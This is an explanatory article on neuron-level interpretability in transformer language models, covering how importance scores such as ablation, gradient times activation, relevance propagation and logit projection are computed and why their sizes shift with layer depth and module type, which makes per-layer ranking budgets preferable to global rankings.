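# Comparing neuron importance scores across network depth: why global rankings mislead and how per-layer budgets work

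## Neurons, importance scores and the two ways of ranking them

Interpretability researchers examine the internal parts of a trained neural network to explain how it produces its outputs. The neuron, a single numerical channel inside one layer, is the smallest part of a large language model that they commonly study, and a mid-sized model has several hundred thousand of them. To find the few that matter for a behaviour, such as recalling a capital city or writing Python, researchers give every neuron an importance score, sort the neurons by score and intervene on those at the top. Sorting makes sense only if the scores share a scale, and whether scores from different depths do so depends on how a neuron affects the model's output and what the score measures.

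### The residual stream and its writes

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. For each position in the text it carries a vector, the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Every layer contains two modules: an attention module, which brings in information from other positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network), which processes each position on its own. Each module reads the stream and adds its output back to it. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, write the stream after layer l as

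hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Aₗ + Fₗ

where A is the attention output and F the MLP output. After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits, one raw number per token, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities.

The output of a module breaks down further. Its last step multiplies a list of activations by a matrix, and that product equals a weighted sum of the matrix's columns. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, use this identity to split both kinds of module:

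MLP output = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ

attention output = Σᵢ cᵢoᵢ

A neuron is a channel that contributes one term to such a sum. Its activation (aⱼ or cᵢ) scales an output vector (wⱼ or oᵢ) that is fixed after training, and the product is the neuron's write. The split is exact, apart from a constant bias that some older models add.

In most current models, the activation of an MLP neuron is the product of a value and a gate. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (2024) gives the usual form of the layer as (xWᵁ ⊙ SiLU(xWᴳ))Wᴰ, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and SiLU is a smooth function. Here xWᵁ supplies the values, SiLU(xWᴳ) supplies the gates, and the rows of Wᴰ (columns in some notations) are the neurons' output vectors. The activation can be positive or negative, and a strongly negative activation changes the layer's output as much as an equally strong positive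 one, in the opposite direction.

Llama-7B, one of the models that Yu and Ananiadou studied, has 32 layers, each with 11,008 MLP neurons and 4,096 attention neurons, or about 483,000 neurons in total. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) instead score the channels of the gate projection in the MLP and of the query, key and value projections in attention. These channels are rows of weights that help determine a write, one step before the additive terms above.

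### Ablation

The simplest way to test whether a neuron matters is to remove it. In zero-ablation, a researcher sets the neuron's activation to zero, reruns the model on the same input and compares the outputs. If P(a) is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has its normal activation a, the effect of ablation is P(a) − P(0). All later layers recompute after the removal, so this difference includes the neuron's effects through other neurons as well as its direct contribution to the logits. Zero-ablation requires one run per neuron per input, which Yamamoto and colleagues give as their reason for using an approximation.

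Single-neuron ablation also has problems as a ground truth. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports ablations in a model with 250,880 MLP neurons, measured by the change in the model's loss on its own reasoning text. The median effect of one neuron was 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, well below the measurement floor of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ found with a sham perturbation of rounding size. Individual effects also cancelled when neurons were combined into groups.

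Redundancy adds a second difficulty. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". They switched off nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers and then removed members of the group. Removing any one member barely changed the prediction, with a mean KL divergence of 0.06 to 0.07 (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, zero when they agree). Removing all six raised it to 4.56. One-at-a-time ablation would therefore rate each of these neurons as nearly unimportant. Some neurons do have large effects individually, even when the median effect is tiny. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

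### Scores from activations and weights

Mean activation takes the least compute of any score, since it needs only forward passes. It averages a neuron's activation over n observations, (1/n) Σₜ aⱼ(t), and ignores the length and direction of the neuron's output vector. Multiplying the absolute activation by the output vector's length gives the size of the neuron's write, but does not show whether the write favours the answer of interest.

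Weight magnitude, |Wᵢⱼ|, comes from pruning, the practice of deleting parts of a network to make it smaller or faster. It applies to single weights, the individual entries of a matrix, and needs no data at all. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced the Wanda score, which multiplies the magnitude by the size of the input that the weight receives:

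Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂

Here ‖Xⱼ‖₂ is the Euclidean norm of input channel j over a set of sample tokens. The second factor is included because, in a unit that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, deleting the smaller weight w₁ may do more damage than deleting w₂ if x₁ is far larger than x₂. This case is common enough to matter because large language models contain a few channels about 100 times larger than typical ones.

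### Scores from gradients

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when one internal quantity changes slightly. Combined with the activation, it yields an estimate of the ablation effect. Yamamoto and colleagues derive it by a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the output as a straight line near the neuron's actual activation a:

P(u) ≈ P(a) + (∂P/∂a)(u − a)

Setting u to zero and rearranging gives

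P(a) − P(0) ≈ a · ∂P/∂a

The right-hand side is gradient times activation, which one forward and one backward pass compute for every neuron. Published versions differ. Shilov and colleagues take the absolute value and differentiate the log-probability of the model's own top prediction, while Yamamoto and colleagues keep the sign and take the maximum over token positions. A related method, attribution patching, replaces the activation with the difference in activation between two contrasting inputs. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to "keys" but not to "key", which scores highly only if the model's prediction also depends on that neuron.

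Both the gradient and the activation seem to make the score more useful. Shilov and colleagues searched for groups of cooperating neurons using several scores, and counted the prompts for which at least one group passed their ablation tests. This happened for 9.94% of prompts with gradient times activation and 6.31% with the gradient alone. Activation alone reached 2.72%, slightly less than the 2.91% that came from shuffling neurons between groups within each layer.

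The straight-line assumption fails where the network is nonlinear. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) describes two resulting errors, saturation and overshoot. In saturation, the score is zero even though the output depends on the unit. For example, if a unit's value is 2 and the next step caps it at 1, a small change in the unit has no effect, so the gradient and the score are zero, although the output depends entirely on the unit. In overshoot, the score is too high. If the next step outputs only the amount above 1, a unit at 1.1 yields an output of 0.1 but a score of 1.1.

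Integrated gradients avoid both errors by adding up gradients along a path. For an input x and a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, the score of input feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Dhamdhere and colleagues extend this to a hidden unit y by the chain rule and call the result conductance:

Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that total conductance is equivalent to path integrated gradients computed directly on the hidden layer, which makes it much easier to calculate. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) uses a simpler path, raising one MLP neuron from zero to its actual activation a and integrating the gradient of the correct answer's probability P along the way. Because only that neuron changes, the exact integral is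 P(a) − P(0), which is the neuron's ablation effect.

Which score agrees best with ablation is less clear than the theory suggests. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared three scores with single-filter ablation in a vision network, using 100 images. The correlation was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for activation. They warn that the test favours gradient times activation, because ablating filters one by one resembles taking a discrete gradient. When they trained image classifiers on the five top-scoring filters, conductance did best, with 68.9% accuracy against 56.9%.

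The conductance scores in a hidden layer add up to F(x) − F(x′), the same total at every depth, when every path from input to output passes through that layer. A transformer's residual stream carries information around each module, so the neurons of a single MLP account for only part of the total, and that part can vary from layer to layer.

### Relevance propagation and projection onto the logits

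Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the chosen logit and distributes it backwards. At a linear step with output zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢwᵢⱼ, each input receives a share in proportion to its contribution:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

Activation functions pass relevance through unchanged. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) states the conservation principle that the relevances at each layer sum to the predicted logit. Real networks satisfy this only approximately. Biases and numerical stabilisers absorb some relevance, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that normalisation and attention break conservation because their coefficients depend on the input. Several LRP rules for transformers therefore hold those coefficients fixed during the backward pass, whereas AttnLRP, a widely used variant, also propagates relevance through the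 softmax and the query–key product. In practice, LRP is closely related to gradient times activation. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements it as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, which also takes one backward pass.

Projection onto the logits needs no backward pass. The stream is a sum of writes and the unembedding is linear, so, leaving aside the final normalisation, the write aⱼwⱼ adds aⱼ(eₜ · wⱼ) to the logit of token t, where eₜ is that token's row in the unembedding matrix. A larger logit need not mean a larger probability. Yu and Ananiadou illustrate this with a four-word vocabulary: adding 3, 1, 1, 1 to the four logits produces the same probabilities as adding 6, 4, 4, 4, because softmax responds only to differences. Their own score is the increase in log-probability when the write v joins the stream at its layer:

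log p(t | hₗ₋₁ + Aₗ + v) − log p(t | hₗ₋₁ + Aₗ)

Yu and Ananiadou tested eight scores in Llama-7B by zeroing the ten MLP neurons that each score ranked highest for each of 3,141 factual questions. The average probability of the right answer fell from 21.5% to 9.2% with their own score and to 10.8% with plain log-probability. It rose slightly, to 22.9%, when they removed the neurons with the largest activations, and to 22.6% when they removed those with the largest writes. For this task, the direction of a write mattered far more than its size. Projecting writes onto a token misses neurons whose effect is indirect, so they use a separate score for "query neurons", which activate the neurons that promote the answer. Wang and colleagues' score, residual-direction alignment, projects each write onto the output of its own module instead of onto a token.

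### Score, select, ablate, measure

Most studies compute these scores for each neuron on examples of a task, average them over the examples, select the top k neurons, set those neurons to zero and measure what the model can no longer do. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (Onami, Ma and colleagues, 2026) traces this procedure to work on factual knowledge and lists its later applications to social bias, particular languages and cultures.

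Their own study covers law, mathematics, medicine and translation in seven models. In Qwen3-8B, suppressing the top 0.5% of neurons for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, cut accuracy from 80.1% to 0.8%, while suppressing the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 74.9%. In Gemma-3-12b-it, however, suppressing random neurons cut the score on a Swiss law examination from 39.8% to 7.4%.

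The effect of removing neurons needs to be measured carefully even when it is large. Wang and colleagues ranked MLP neurons in Qwen3-4B by mean activation on MBPP+, a set of Python tasks, and zeroed the top five in each layer. Accuracy fell from 83.5% to 3.7% on HumanEval+, another Python benchmark, but only from 82.3% to 81.8% on MBPP+. A general loss of programming skill would have sharply reduced accuracy on both.

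Pruning deletes the components with the lowest importance scores. When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B, its mean accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2% if they chose the weights by Wanda score, and to 46.9% if they chose them by magnitude.

The goal of behaviour editing is narrower. To stop models from repeating themselves endlessly, *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) picks a candidate layer and scores all its MLP neurons by gradient times activation. It then checks the highest-scoring neurons by exact ablation and full text generation.

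### Global ranking and stratified selection

A global ranking sorts all the network's neurons by raw score into one list and takes the top. Onami and colleagues select their 0.5% this way, so the number of neurons each layer supplies depends only on the scores.

Stratified selection ranks neurons only against others in the same layer and module, then takes a number or share from the top of each group. The researcher sets this number or share, called the per-layer budget, before comparing any scores. Shilov and colleagues, for example, took five MLP neurons per layer.

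Yamamoto and colleagues took an approach between global and per-layer ranking, with one threshold for all MLP neurons (1%) and another for all attention neurons (0.2%). Sun and colleagues used groups smaller than a layer, comparing weights only within each row of a matrix. They call a set of weights ranked against one another a comparison group. In language models, comparing within rows worked better than comparing across a whole layer, even with plain weight magnitude as the score. They saw no such advantage in image classifiers.

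The choice between the two methods depends on when a researcher can compare a score in layer 3 with a score in layer 30. Mean activations are hard to compare across layers because the effect of an activation of 5 depends on the output vector it multiplies and on everything downstream. Gradient times activation and ablation both give scores in the same unit in every layer, a change in the probability of an answer, but a common unit may still not be enough. In the repetition-loop experiments on a Gemma 4 model, ablating one layer at a time showed a large effect on the looping token at layers 28 and 29. The experimenters attributed this to the position of those layers at the end of the network, where the model writes out its answer, rather than to any role in the loop.

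## Why score sizes change with depth and module type

A neuron's importance score depends partly on the layer it is in. Layers differ in the length of the vectors they add to the residual stream, how strongly the output responds to those vectors, their distance from the unembedding matrix, and how many neurons share each module's output. Each family of scores combines these factors differently, so scores can rise or fall with depth, and some change much more than others.

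### Growth of the residual stream

In most current language models, a module reads a normalised copy of the residual stream. A normalisation step (LN) rescales the vector to a standard length and multiplies each channel by a learned number, its gain. The output of the module f then joins the stream without any rescaling:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + f(LN(hₗ))

Engineers call this design Pre-LN. No step shortens the stream itself, so it tends to lengthen as modules add to it.

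*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives an argument for why the later additions should also get longer. If L modules have each added an independent random vector of length 1, the squared lengths add up on average, so the stream has a length of about √L. To overwrite what is already there, the next module needs an output of about the same length, which is 5 after 25 additions. Training usually penalises large weights, so the paper suggests that the extra length probably comes from the gains, which amplify what each module reads.

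Published accounts disagree about how fast the stream grows with depth. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives linear growth of the forward output in Pre-LN models. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes exponential growth in the output variance, which is the spread of the stream's values across channels and is proportional to the stream's squared length when the values average zero. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) cites the 2025 paper for sub-exponential growth.

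Either pattern can arise, depending on the length of the updates. If all updates have the same length and are unrelated in direction to the current stream, the stream's squared length grows linearly with depth. If each update is still unrelated in direction but 30% as long as the current stream, the squared length is multiplied by 1.09 at each layer, so the length grows by 4.4% per layer, or almost fivefold over 36 layers. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, the length grows by about 4.5% per layer over much of the model's depth.

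Many scores depend on the length of each update to the residual stream, not the length of the stream itself. If the updates are equal, the stream grows, but this growth doesn't raise a score based on update length. If the stream grows at a steady exponential rate, the updates must get longer too, because an update can't lengthen the stream by more than its own length. At 4.5% growth per layer, each update must be at least 4.5% as long as the stream it is added to.

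Muhtar and colleagues measured the effect of depth by training models from scratch with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers. They kept all other settings fixed except the learning rate, which they tuned separately. As the number of layers rose, the variance at the last layer increased and the layers moved closer to the identity, meaning that they passed their input on with little relative change. To find out which layers were still substantially nonlinear, Muhtar and colleagues replaced each one with its best linear approximation. In the 32-layer model, only a little over half of these replacements raised the loss by more than 10%.

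A late update can therefore be longer than an early one and still change the stream by a smaller proportion. Sun and colleagues call the weak contribution of deep layers the "curse of depth". They report it in the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families, where they found nearly half of the layers to be less effective than expected. A score based on the absolute length of updates may rise with depth even as the layers contribute less.

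The growth rate also varies between models. Muhtar and colleagues found lower variance with stronger weight decay (the penalty on large weights) and with longer text sequences. They also found it with grouped-query attention, in which attention heads share keys and values, and with mixture-of-experts layers, which run only some of their MLP blocks for each token. Sun and colleagues reduce the growth directly by multiplying the normalised input at layer l by 1/√l. A depth correction worked out on one model may therefore be wrong for another, even if both have the same number of layers.

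### Residual-direction alignment

For scores computed in a forward pass, the link to update length can be exact. The residual-direction alignment of Wang and colleagues compares each neuron's write with the combined output of its module. Let vⱼ = aⱼwⱼ be the write of neuron j, and let u be the module's update, the sum of all its writes. Dividing u by its own length gives the update direction û, and the score is the part of the write that points along it:

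eⱼ = vⱼ · û, where û = u / ‖u‖

A positive score means the neuron pushes in the direction of the module's total update, and a negative score means it pushes against it. For example, suppose a module has four neurons with the writes (3, 1), (2, −1), (0, 4) and (0, −4). They sum to (5, 0), so the update has length 5 and points along the first axis. The scores are 3, 2, 0 and 0. The last two neurons make the longest writes, but those writes cancel each other in the update.

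The four scores add up to 5, the length of the update. This holds for any module, because

Σⱼ eⱼ = (Σⱼ vⱼ) · û = u · û = ‖u‖

The mean score in a module with N neurons is therefore ‖u‖/N. Wang and colleagues also show that eⱼ is the rate at which the update's length changes as neuron j's write is scaled. Both results hold only when the reference direction is the module's own update, because projecting onto the whole stream would mix in everything earlier layers had written.

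The identity makes the scores exact within a module, but it also ties them to the module's scale. Take two MLP modules with 10,000 neurons each, an early one with an update of length 5 and a late one with an update of length 50. The mean score is 0.0005 in the early module and 0.005 in the late one. An early neuron with five times its module's mean score has a score of 0.0025, which is only half the mean in the late module. If the late module is a copy of the early one with every write ten times longer, its neurons rank in the same order, but a list sorted across both modules will have many more late neurons than early ones near the top.

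The identity determines only the mean score. High ranks also depend on how unevenly the neurons share the update. If a single neuron in the early module supplied 2 of the 5 units, it would outrank almost every neuron in the late module. A longer update raises a layer's average score but does not guarantee that the layer contains the highest-scoring neurons. Wang and colleagues do find that high scores concentrate in later layers, and they conclude that scores are not directly comparable across layers.

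Other forward-pass scores reflect the growth to different degrees, depending on where it arises. If training doubles the gains in front of a gated MLP, the values double and the gates that are well above zero approximately double, so the activations of those neurons grow about fourfold and mean activation rises with them. Weight magnitude stays the same because the gains are separate parameters, while the Wanda score rises through its input factor. If the growth came from longer output vectors instead, the length of the write would reflect it but mean activation would not.

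### The lower bound in RACE's final score

An alignment score describes one observation, which is one token position in one text. RACE combines a neuron's scores over n observations into a single number, the conservative alignment magnitude (CAM), which is larger for neurons whose alignment is high and stable.

The method treats the n scores as draws from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and variance. It starts from a prior, a provisional distribution over the two unknowns, and updates it with the data. CAM is a lower credible bound: the value that the neuron's true mean exceeds with 95% probability under the updated distribution, or zero if that value is negative. With the default settings,

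CAM = max(0, μ − t·s)

μ = nē / (n + 1)

s² = β / [(1 + n/2)(1 + n)]

β = 1 + SS/2 + nē² / [2(n + 1)]

Here ē is the neuron's average score, SS is the sum of squared deviations from that average, and t is a constant from Student's t-distribution, about 1.65 for large n. The 1 at the start of β is β₀, which comes from the prior. Wang and colleagues point out that it keeps some uncertainty penalty even for a neuron with no measured variation, so that a tiny but constant signal does not look certain.

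These formulas imply a consequence for layers of different scale that Wang and colleagues do not report. Suppose every write in a layer becomes ten times longer. The average ē grows by a factor of 10 and SS by a factor of 100. Without the prior's constant, β would also grow by a factor of 100, the penalty t·s by a factor of 10, and CAM by a factor of exactly 10. But the constant stays at 1, so the penalty has a minimum absolute size, which is larger relative to the scores in layers where all scores are small.

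For a perfectly stable neuron, SS is zero, so CAM is above zero only if ē exceeds roughly 2.33/n. The table gives this threshold for four observation counts and compares it with the average scores of the two modules above.

| Observations (n) | Minimum mean score | Multiple of the early module's average (0.0005) | Multiple of the late module's average (0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.023 | 47 | 4.7 |
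| 378 | 0.0062 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 98,560 | 0.000024 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 705,426 | 0.0000033 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |

With 100 observations, an early neuron has to contribute 47 times its module's average to score at all, while a late neuron needs less than five times. The penalty also widens the relative gap between neurons that do score. For example, a stable early neuron and a stable late neuron, each at 60 times its module's average, have mean scores of 0.03 and 0.3, a ratio of 10. After the penalty, their CAM scores are about 0.0066 and 0.273, a ratio of about 42.

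The effect almost disappears with enough data. The two largest counts in the table come from Wang and colleagues' runs of Qwen3-4B on MBPP+, a set of Python tasks, and MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. At 98,560 observations, the same two neurons keep a ratio very close to 10, so the depth trend in their published scores must come mainly from the alignments themselves. The prior becomes a concern in small scoring runs, such as a variant that recorded only the first generated token for each of the 378 MBPP+ prompts. Suppression based on that variant was much weaker, but the smaller sample could explain this even if the prior had no effect.

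Wang and colleagues tested the prior by varying β₀ between 0.001 and 1,000, together with the other prior settings. The top 1% of neurons hardly changed, with a Jaccard similarity (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set) of at least 0.98. They attribute this stability to large samples. However, their method ranks neurons within each layer, where all neurons share roughly the same scale and a common penalty barely changes the order of stable neurons. Their result is therefore weaker evidence that a ranking across layers would be stable.

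### Gradient scores

Gradient times activation multiplies the length of a write by the sensitivity of the output to it. Let y be the output of interest and gₗ its gradient with respect to the residual stream just after layer l. The chain rule turns the score of an MLP neuron into

aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ = vⱼ · gₗ = ‖vⱼ‖ · ‖gₗ‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the write and the gradient. Longer writes in late layers raise the score. The gradient, however, is often larger in early layers, because an early write can influence the output through every module that follows.

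A network with one channel and two modules shows how the write can grow with depth while the gradient shrinks. The stream starts at 1. The first module adds a copy of the stream, which brings it to 2, and the second adds twice the stream, which brings it to 6. The first module writes 1 unit, which raises the output by 3 because the second module amplifies it, so its score is 3. The second module writes 4 units, each of which raises the output by 1, so its score is 4. The second module's write is four times as large as the first's, but its gradient is only a third as large, so the score rises only from 3 to 4.

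If the second module instead adds only 0.75 times the stream, its write is 1.5, which is still longer than the first module's, and its score is also 1.5. The first module's gradient is 1.75, so its score is 1.75. The second module now has the lower score despite its longer write, and only its strength has changed.

Normalisation strengthens the opposition between the two factors. If the stream becomes ten times longer, its normalised copy stays the same length, and a write of a given length changes that copy only a tenth as much. Writes into the short early stream therefore have more effect per unit of length on the next modules' input. *Transformers Get Stable* describes the same effect on the gradient, which increases at every layer as it passes back through a Pre-LN model, by a fraction inversely proportional to the variance of the stream there.

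Under strong simplifying assumptions, the two effects combine into a simple rule. Let Hₗ be the length of the stream after layer l and uₗ the length of the update that the layer adds. Assume that updates are unrelated in direction to the stream, that the gradients passed back through a layer are unrelated to those that bypass it, and that a 1% change in a layer's input changes its update by about 1%. Passing back through layer k then multiplies the squared gradient by 1 + uₖ²/Hₖ₋₁². Since Hₖ² = Hₖ₋₁² + uₖ², this factor equals Hₖ²/Hₖ₋₁². Multiplying the factors from the last layer N back to layer l leaves

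‖gₗ‖² = ‖g_N‖² · H_N² / Hₗ²

The gradient is therefore proportional to 1/Hₗ, and the typical size of a layer's scores is proportional to uₗ/Hₗ, the length of the layer's update relative to the stream.

The trend with depth then depends on how the updates grow:

- If all updates have the same length, Hₗ grows as √l and scores fall with depth. Layer 32 has about 35% of the typical score of layer 4.
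- If every update is the same fraction of the stream, the growth of the writes and the fall in the gradient cancel, and scores are level.
- If the last layers write unusually long updates for the stream they join, scores rise at the end.

This derivation explains why scores can either grow or shrink with depth, but it cannot predict how they will vary across the layers of a real model. Trained modules are not random, and the angle between a write and the gradient may also change with depth. In the cultural tests of Yamamoto and colleagues, the neurons selected by gradient times activation were mostly in shallow to middle MLP layers, which a rule based on write length alone would not predict.

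Older transformers often used Post-LN, which normalises the residual stream after each addition. This prevents the stream from building up, so the argument from growing length does not apply. According to *Transformers Get Stable*, the gradient in a Post-LN transformer grows or decays exponentially with the number of layers. Gradient scores could then change steeply with depth even if every write to the stream had the same length.

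A depth trend in gradient scores can reflect real differences in what neurons contribute. The one-channel network is linear, so its scores equal the exact effects of ablation, and the two modules do differ in their effect. But a score computed in an intact network may no longer hold once an experimenter has removed other neurons. Song, Yin and colleagues examined this problem in *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models* (2026), where they switched off low-scoring neurons to save computation. Removing neurons changes the gradients but not the activations of other neurons in the same layer, and it changes both in later layers.

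Song and colleagues measured these changes in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, and found them large enough to alter which neurons their method would switch off. A ranking used to ablate neurons throughout the network therefore becomes less reliable in deeper layers, where more of the neurons' inputs have changed. The straight-line approximation seems to have been a smaller problem, since gradient times activation did about as well as integrated gradients on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

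### Why equal totals do not make layers comparable

Conductance scores add up to a fixed total, a property called completeness, but only across a full cut of the network, which is a set of units that every path from input to output must cross. Neurons' scores at different depths could therefore be compared as shares of the same total only if the units scored at each depth form a full cut.

The residual stream as a whole is a full cut. Move the input gradually from the baseline x′ to the actual input x. At every layer, the change in the output is the gradient at the stream, multiplied by the stream's movement and added up along the way:

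y(x) − y(x′) = ∫ gₗ · dhₗ

The same total appears at layer 3 and layer 30. The neurons of one MLP are a different set of units. After the MLP in layer l, the stream is hₗ = mₗ + Fₗ, where mₗ is the stream that entered the MLP and Fₗ is the MLP's output. Substituting this into the integral splits the total into two parts:

y(x) − y(x′) = ∫ gₗ · dmₗ + ∫ gₗ · dFₗ

The first part comes from the skip connection, which carries the stream directly past the MLP. The second is the sum of the MLP neurons' conductances. Completeness fixes the total of the two parts but not how it is divided between them.

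The one-channel network shows this with whole numbers. In its first version, changing the input from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 6. Of those 6 units, 3 pass through the first module and 3 go around it, while 4 pass through the second module and 2 go around it. The two amounts at each module add up to 6, but the modules' own totals, 3 and 4, add up to 7, because the route through both modules counts twice and the route around both doesn't count.

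A module's share of the total score can also be negative, when its output works against the rest of the stream. The rest of the stream then scores more than the total. No general rule makes a module's share rise or fall with depth, so MLP neuron scores can vary with depth in almost any way even if the full stream's total is the same at every depth.

Relevance propagation has the same limitation. At the addition hₗ = mₗ + Fₗ, the basic rule described earlier divides the relevance in each channel in proportion to the two contributions. An MLP that adds 1 to a channel holding 3 receives a quarter of that channel's relevance, but it receives only a tenth if the channel holds 9. The MLP's neurons therefore receive different totals even if relevance is conserved across the full stream. As with the gradient argument above, the size of the update relative to the stream matters more than its absolute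 length.

### Projection onto the logits

Logit projection scores neurons in every layer along the same axis, the unembedding row of the chosen token, and in the same unit, so the scores look comparable. Wang and colleagues argue against such an axis because it tends to favour late-layer neurons, for reasons beyond the length of the vectors they write.

Late layers are closer to the final prediction, so their writes are more likely to point along directions that the unembedding matrix uses. Earlier layers often prepare information that later layers transform. For example, when a model completes "The capital of France is", an early MLP neuron might help represent France as a country. The answer can depend on that neuron even if its write doesn't point towards "Paris".

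The neuron might also write at the position of "France" instead of at the last position, where the model predicts the next word. Only writes at the last position add directly to that prediction, so a projection computed there would miss the neuron's effect.

Wang and colleagues support their case with work on tools that decode the residual stream at intermediate layers. The logit lens applies the final unembedding directly to every layer and often gives unreliable results. The tuned lens refines this method by first learning a separate translation for each layer, and its developers report that it is more predictive and less biased. If each layer needs its own translation, a raw projection partly measures how easily that layer can already be decoded into vocabulary.

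Later modules may also remove what earlier ones wrote. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 example from Janiak and colleagues in GELU-4L, a small four-layer model. Some of its attention heads write directions into the residual stream that later heads and MLPs erase, apparently to free space for other information. Direct logit attribution, which projects each component's output onto the logits, does not account for this erasure, so it gives misleading results for the earlier heads.

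Suppose an early head adds 3 to a token's logit, other modules use the information, and a later module then subtracts the same 3. The direct scores, +3 and −3, correctly sum to zero, but each is misleading on its own. The head scores high even though its contribution never reaches the output. If an experimenter ablates the head, the later module has nothing to erase, and this part of the logit remains at zero.

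In this example the projection overrates an early component, so logit projection does not always favour late layers. But a late write has fewer modules after it that could erase or transform it, so its direct score is more likely to match its final effect. For the last module in the network, the direct effect is the whole effect apart from the final normalisation. According to Wang and colleagues, a ranking by logit projection mixes a neuron's contribution to its own layer with how much of that contribution survives and how close it is to the output.

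Scores based on log-probability, such as Yu and Ananiadou's, also depend on the model's prediction at the neuron's layer. Suppose a write raises the correct token's logit by 2 and leaves the others unchanged. If the token's probability was 0.1%, its log-probability rises by 1.99. If the probability was already 90%, the same write raises it by only 0.09. When the correct token becomes likely partway through the network, the neurons that first make it likely can therefore score far higher than later neurons with equally strong writes. This works against the late-layer bias of raw logits, but it makes a neuron's score depend on the order in which the layers write.

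### Attention and MLP neurons

Scores also differ between the two modules of a single layer, partly because the modules have different widths. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 attention neurons and 14,336 MLP neurons in each layer. If both modules produced updates of the same length, the average alignment score would be 3.5 times higher for an attention neuron, because fewer neurons share the total. The MLP would still have more chances to produce extreme scores, since it has 78% of the layer's neurons.

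The gap widens if a study treats whole attention heads as units. Song and colleagues report that Phi-2 has 32 heads and 10,240 MLP neurons per layer. If the attention and MLP updates were equally long, the average head would have 320 times the score of the average MLP neuron. They also found that score changes caused by deactivating other neurons affected MLP neurons much more than heads. They attribute this to the number of MLP neurons, since a small change is enough to alter the order of 10,240 closely spaced scores.

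Activation functions affect how the scores spread out. Older models such as OPT use ReLU, which sets every negative value to zero, so many MLP neurons have a forward score of zero on a given input. Song and colleagues found almost no zero outputs in models with the smoother functions GELU and SiLU, such as Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. Small outputs in these models still matter. The researchers switched off neurons, starting with the smallest outputs, and measured accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. OPT-6.7B lost less than 5% of its accuracy with over 60% of its neurons switched off, while Llama-3-8B and Phi-2 lost much more with fewer than 20% switched off.

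Attention neurons have no such function between their activation and the stream. Their activations are weighted averages of values from different positions in the text, so they are sensitive to its length. Muhtar and colleagues show that if a head attended equally to T positions with independent values, the variance of its output would be proportional to 1/T. Its typical size would then fall tenfold between a context of 16 tokens and one of 1,600. Real heads concentrate on a few positions, so the actual fall should be smaller. Still, a ranking that mixes the two modules could change with prompt length even if the neurons' roles stayed the same.

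In the models Wang and colleagues studied, attention neurons that rank highly for one kind of text are more likely than high-ranking MLP neurons to rank highly for other kinds too. The same score is therefore weaker evidence of a task-specific role in an attention neuron than in an MLP neuron.

Yamamoto and colleagues chose their separate thresholds for attention and MLP neurons because of a similar difference. They masked growing shares of the top-scoring neurons in Gemma-3-12b and compared the damage on cultural questions with the damage on general language tasks. The extra damage on cultural questions levelled off at a smaller share of attention neurons than of MLP neurons, and masking attention neurons did less damage overall.

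## Where high-scoring neurons sit: measurements across models and methods

Published depth profiles show either the distribution of scores in each layer, the layer's mean score, or the number of neurons each layer contributes to a selection. These measures can disagree. For example, a layer with a high mean score can supply few selected neurons if its neurons all have similar scores. Most papers chart their profiles without listing the values, so the direction of a trend is better supported than its size.

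### Scores that rise toward the output

Wang and colleagues plotted smoothed distributions of RACE's final score, CAM, for attention and MLP neurons in selected layers of Qwen3-4B. Positive scores shift steadily upward with depth. The middle layers have fewer high-scoring neurons than the shallow or deep ones, especially in the MLPs. Both patterns appear on the Python tasks of MBPP+ and the mathematics problems of MATH-500, so they probably come from the model or the score rather than from either task.

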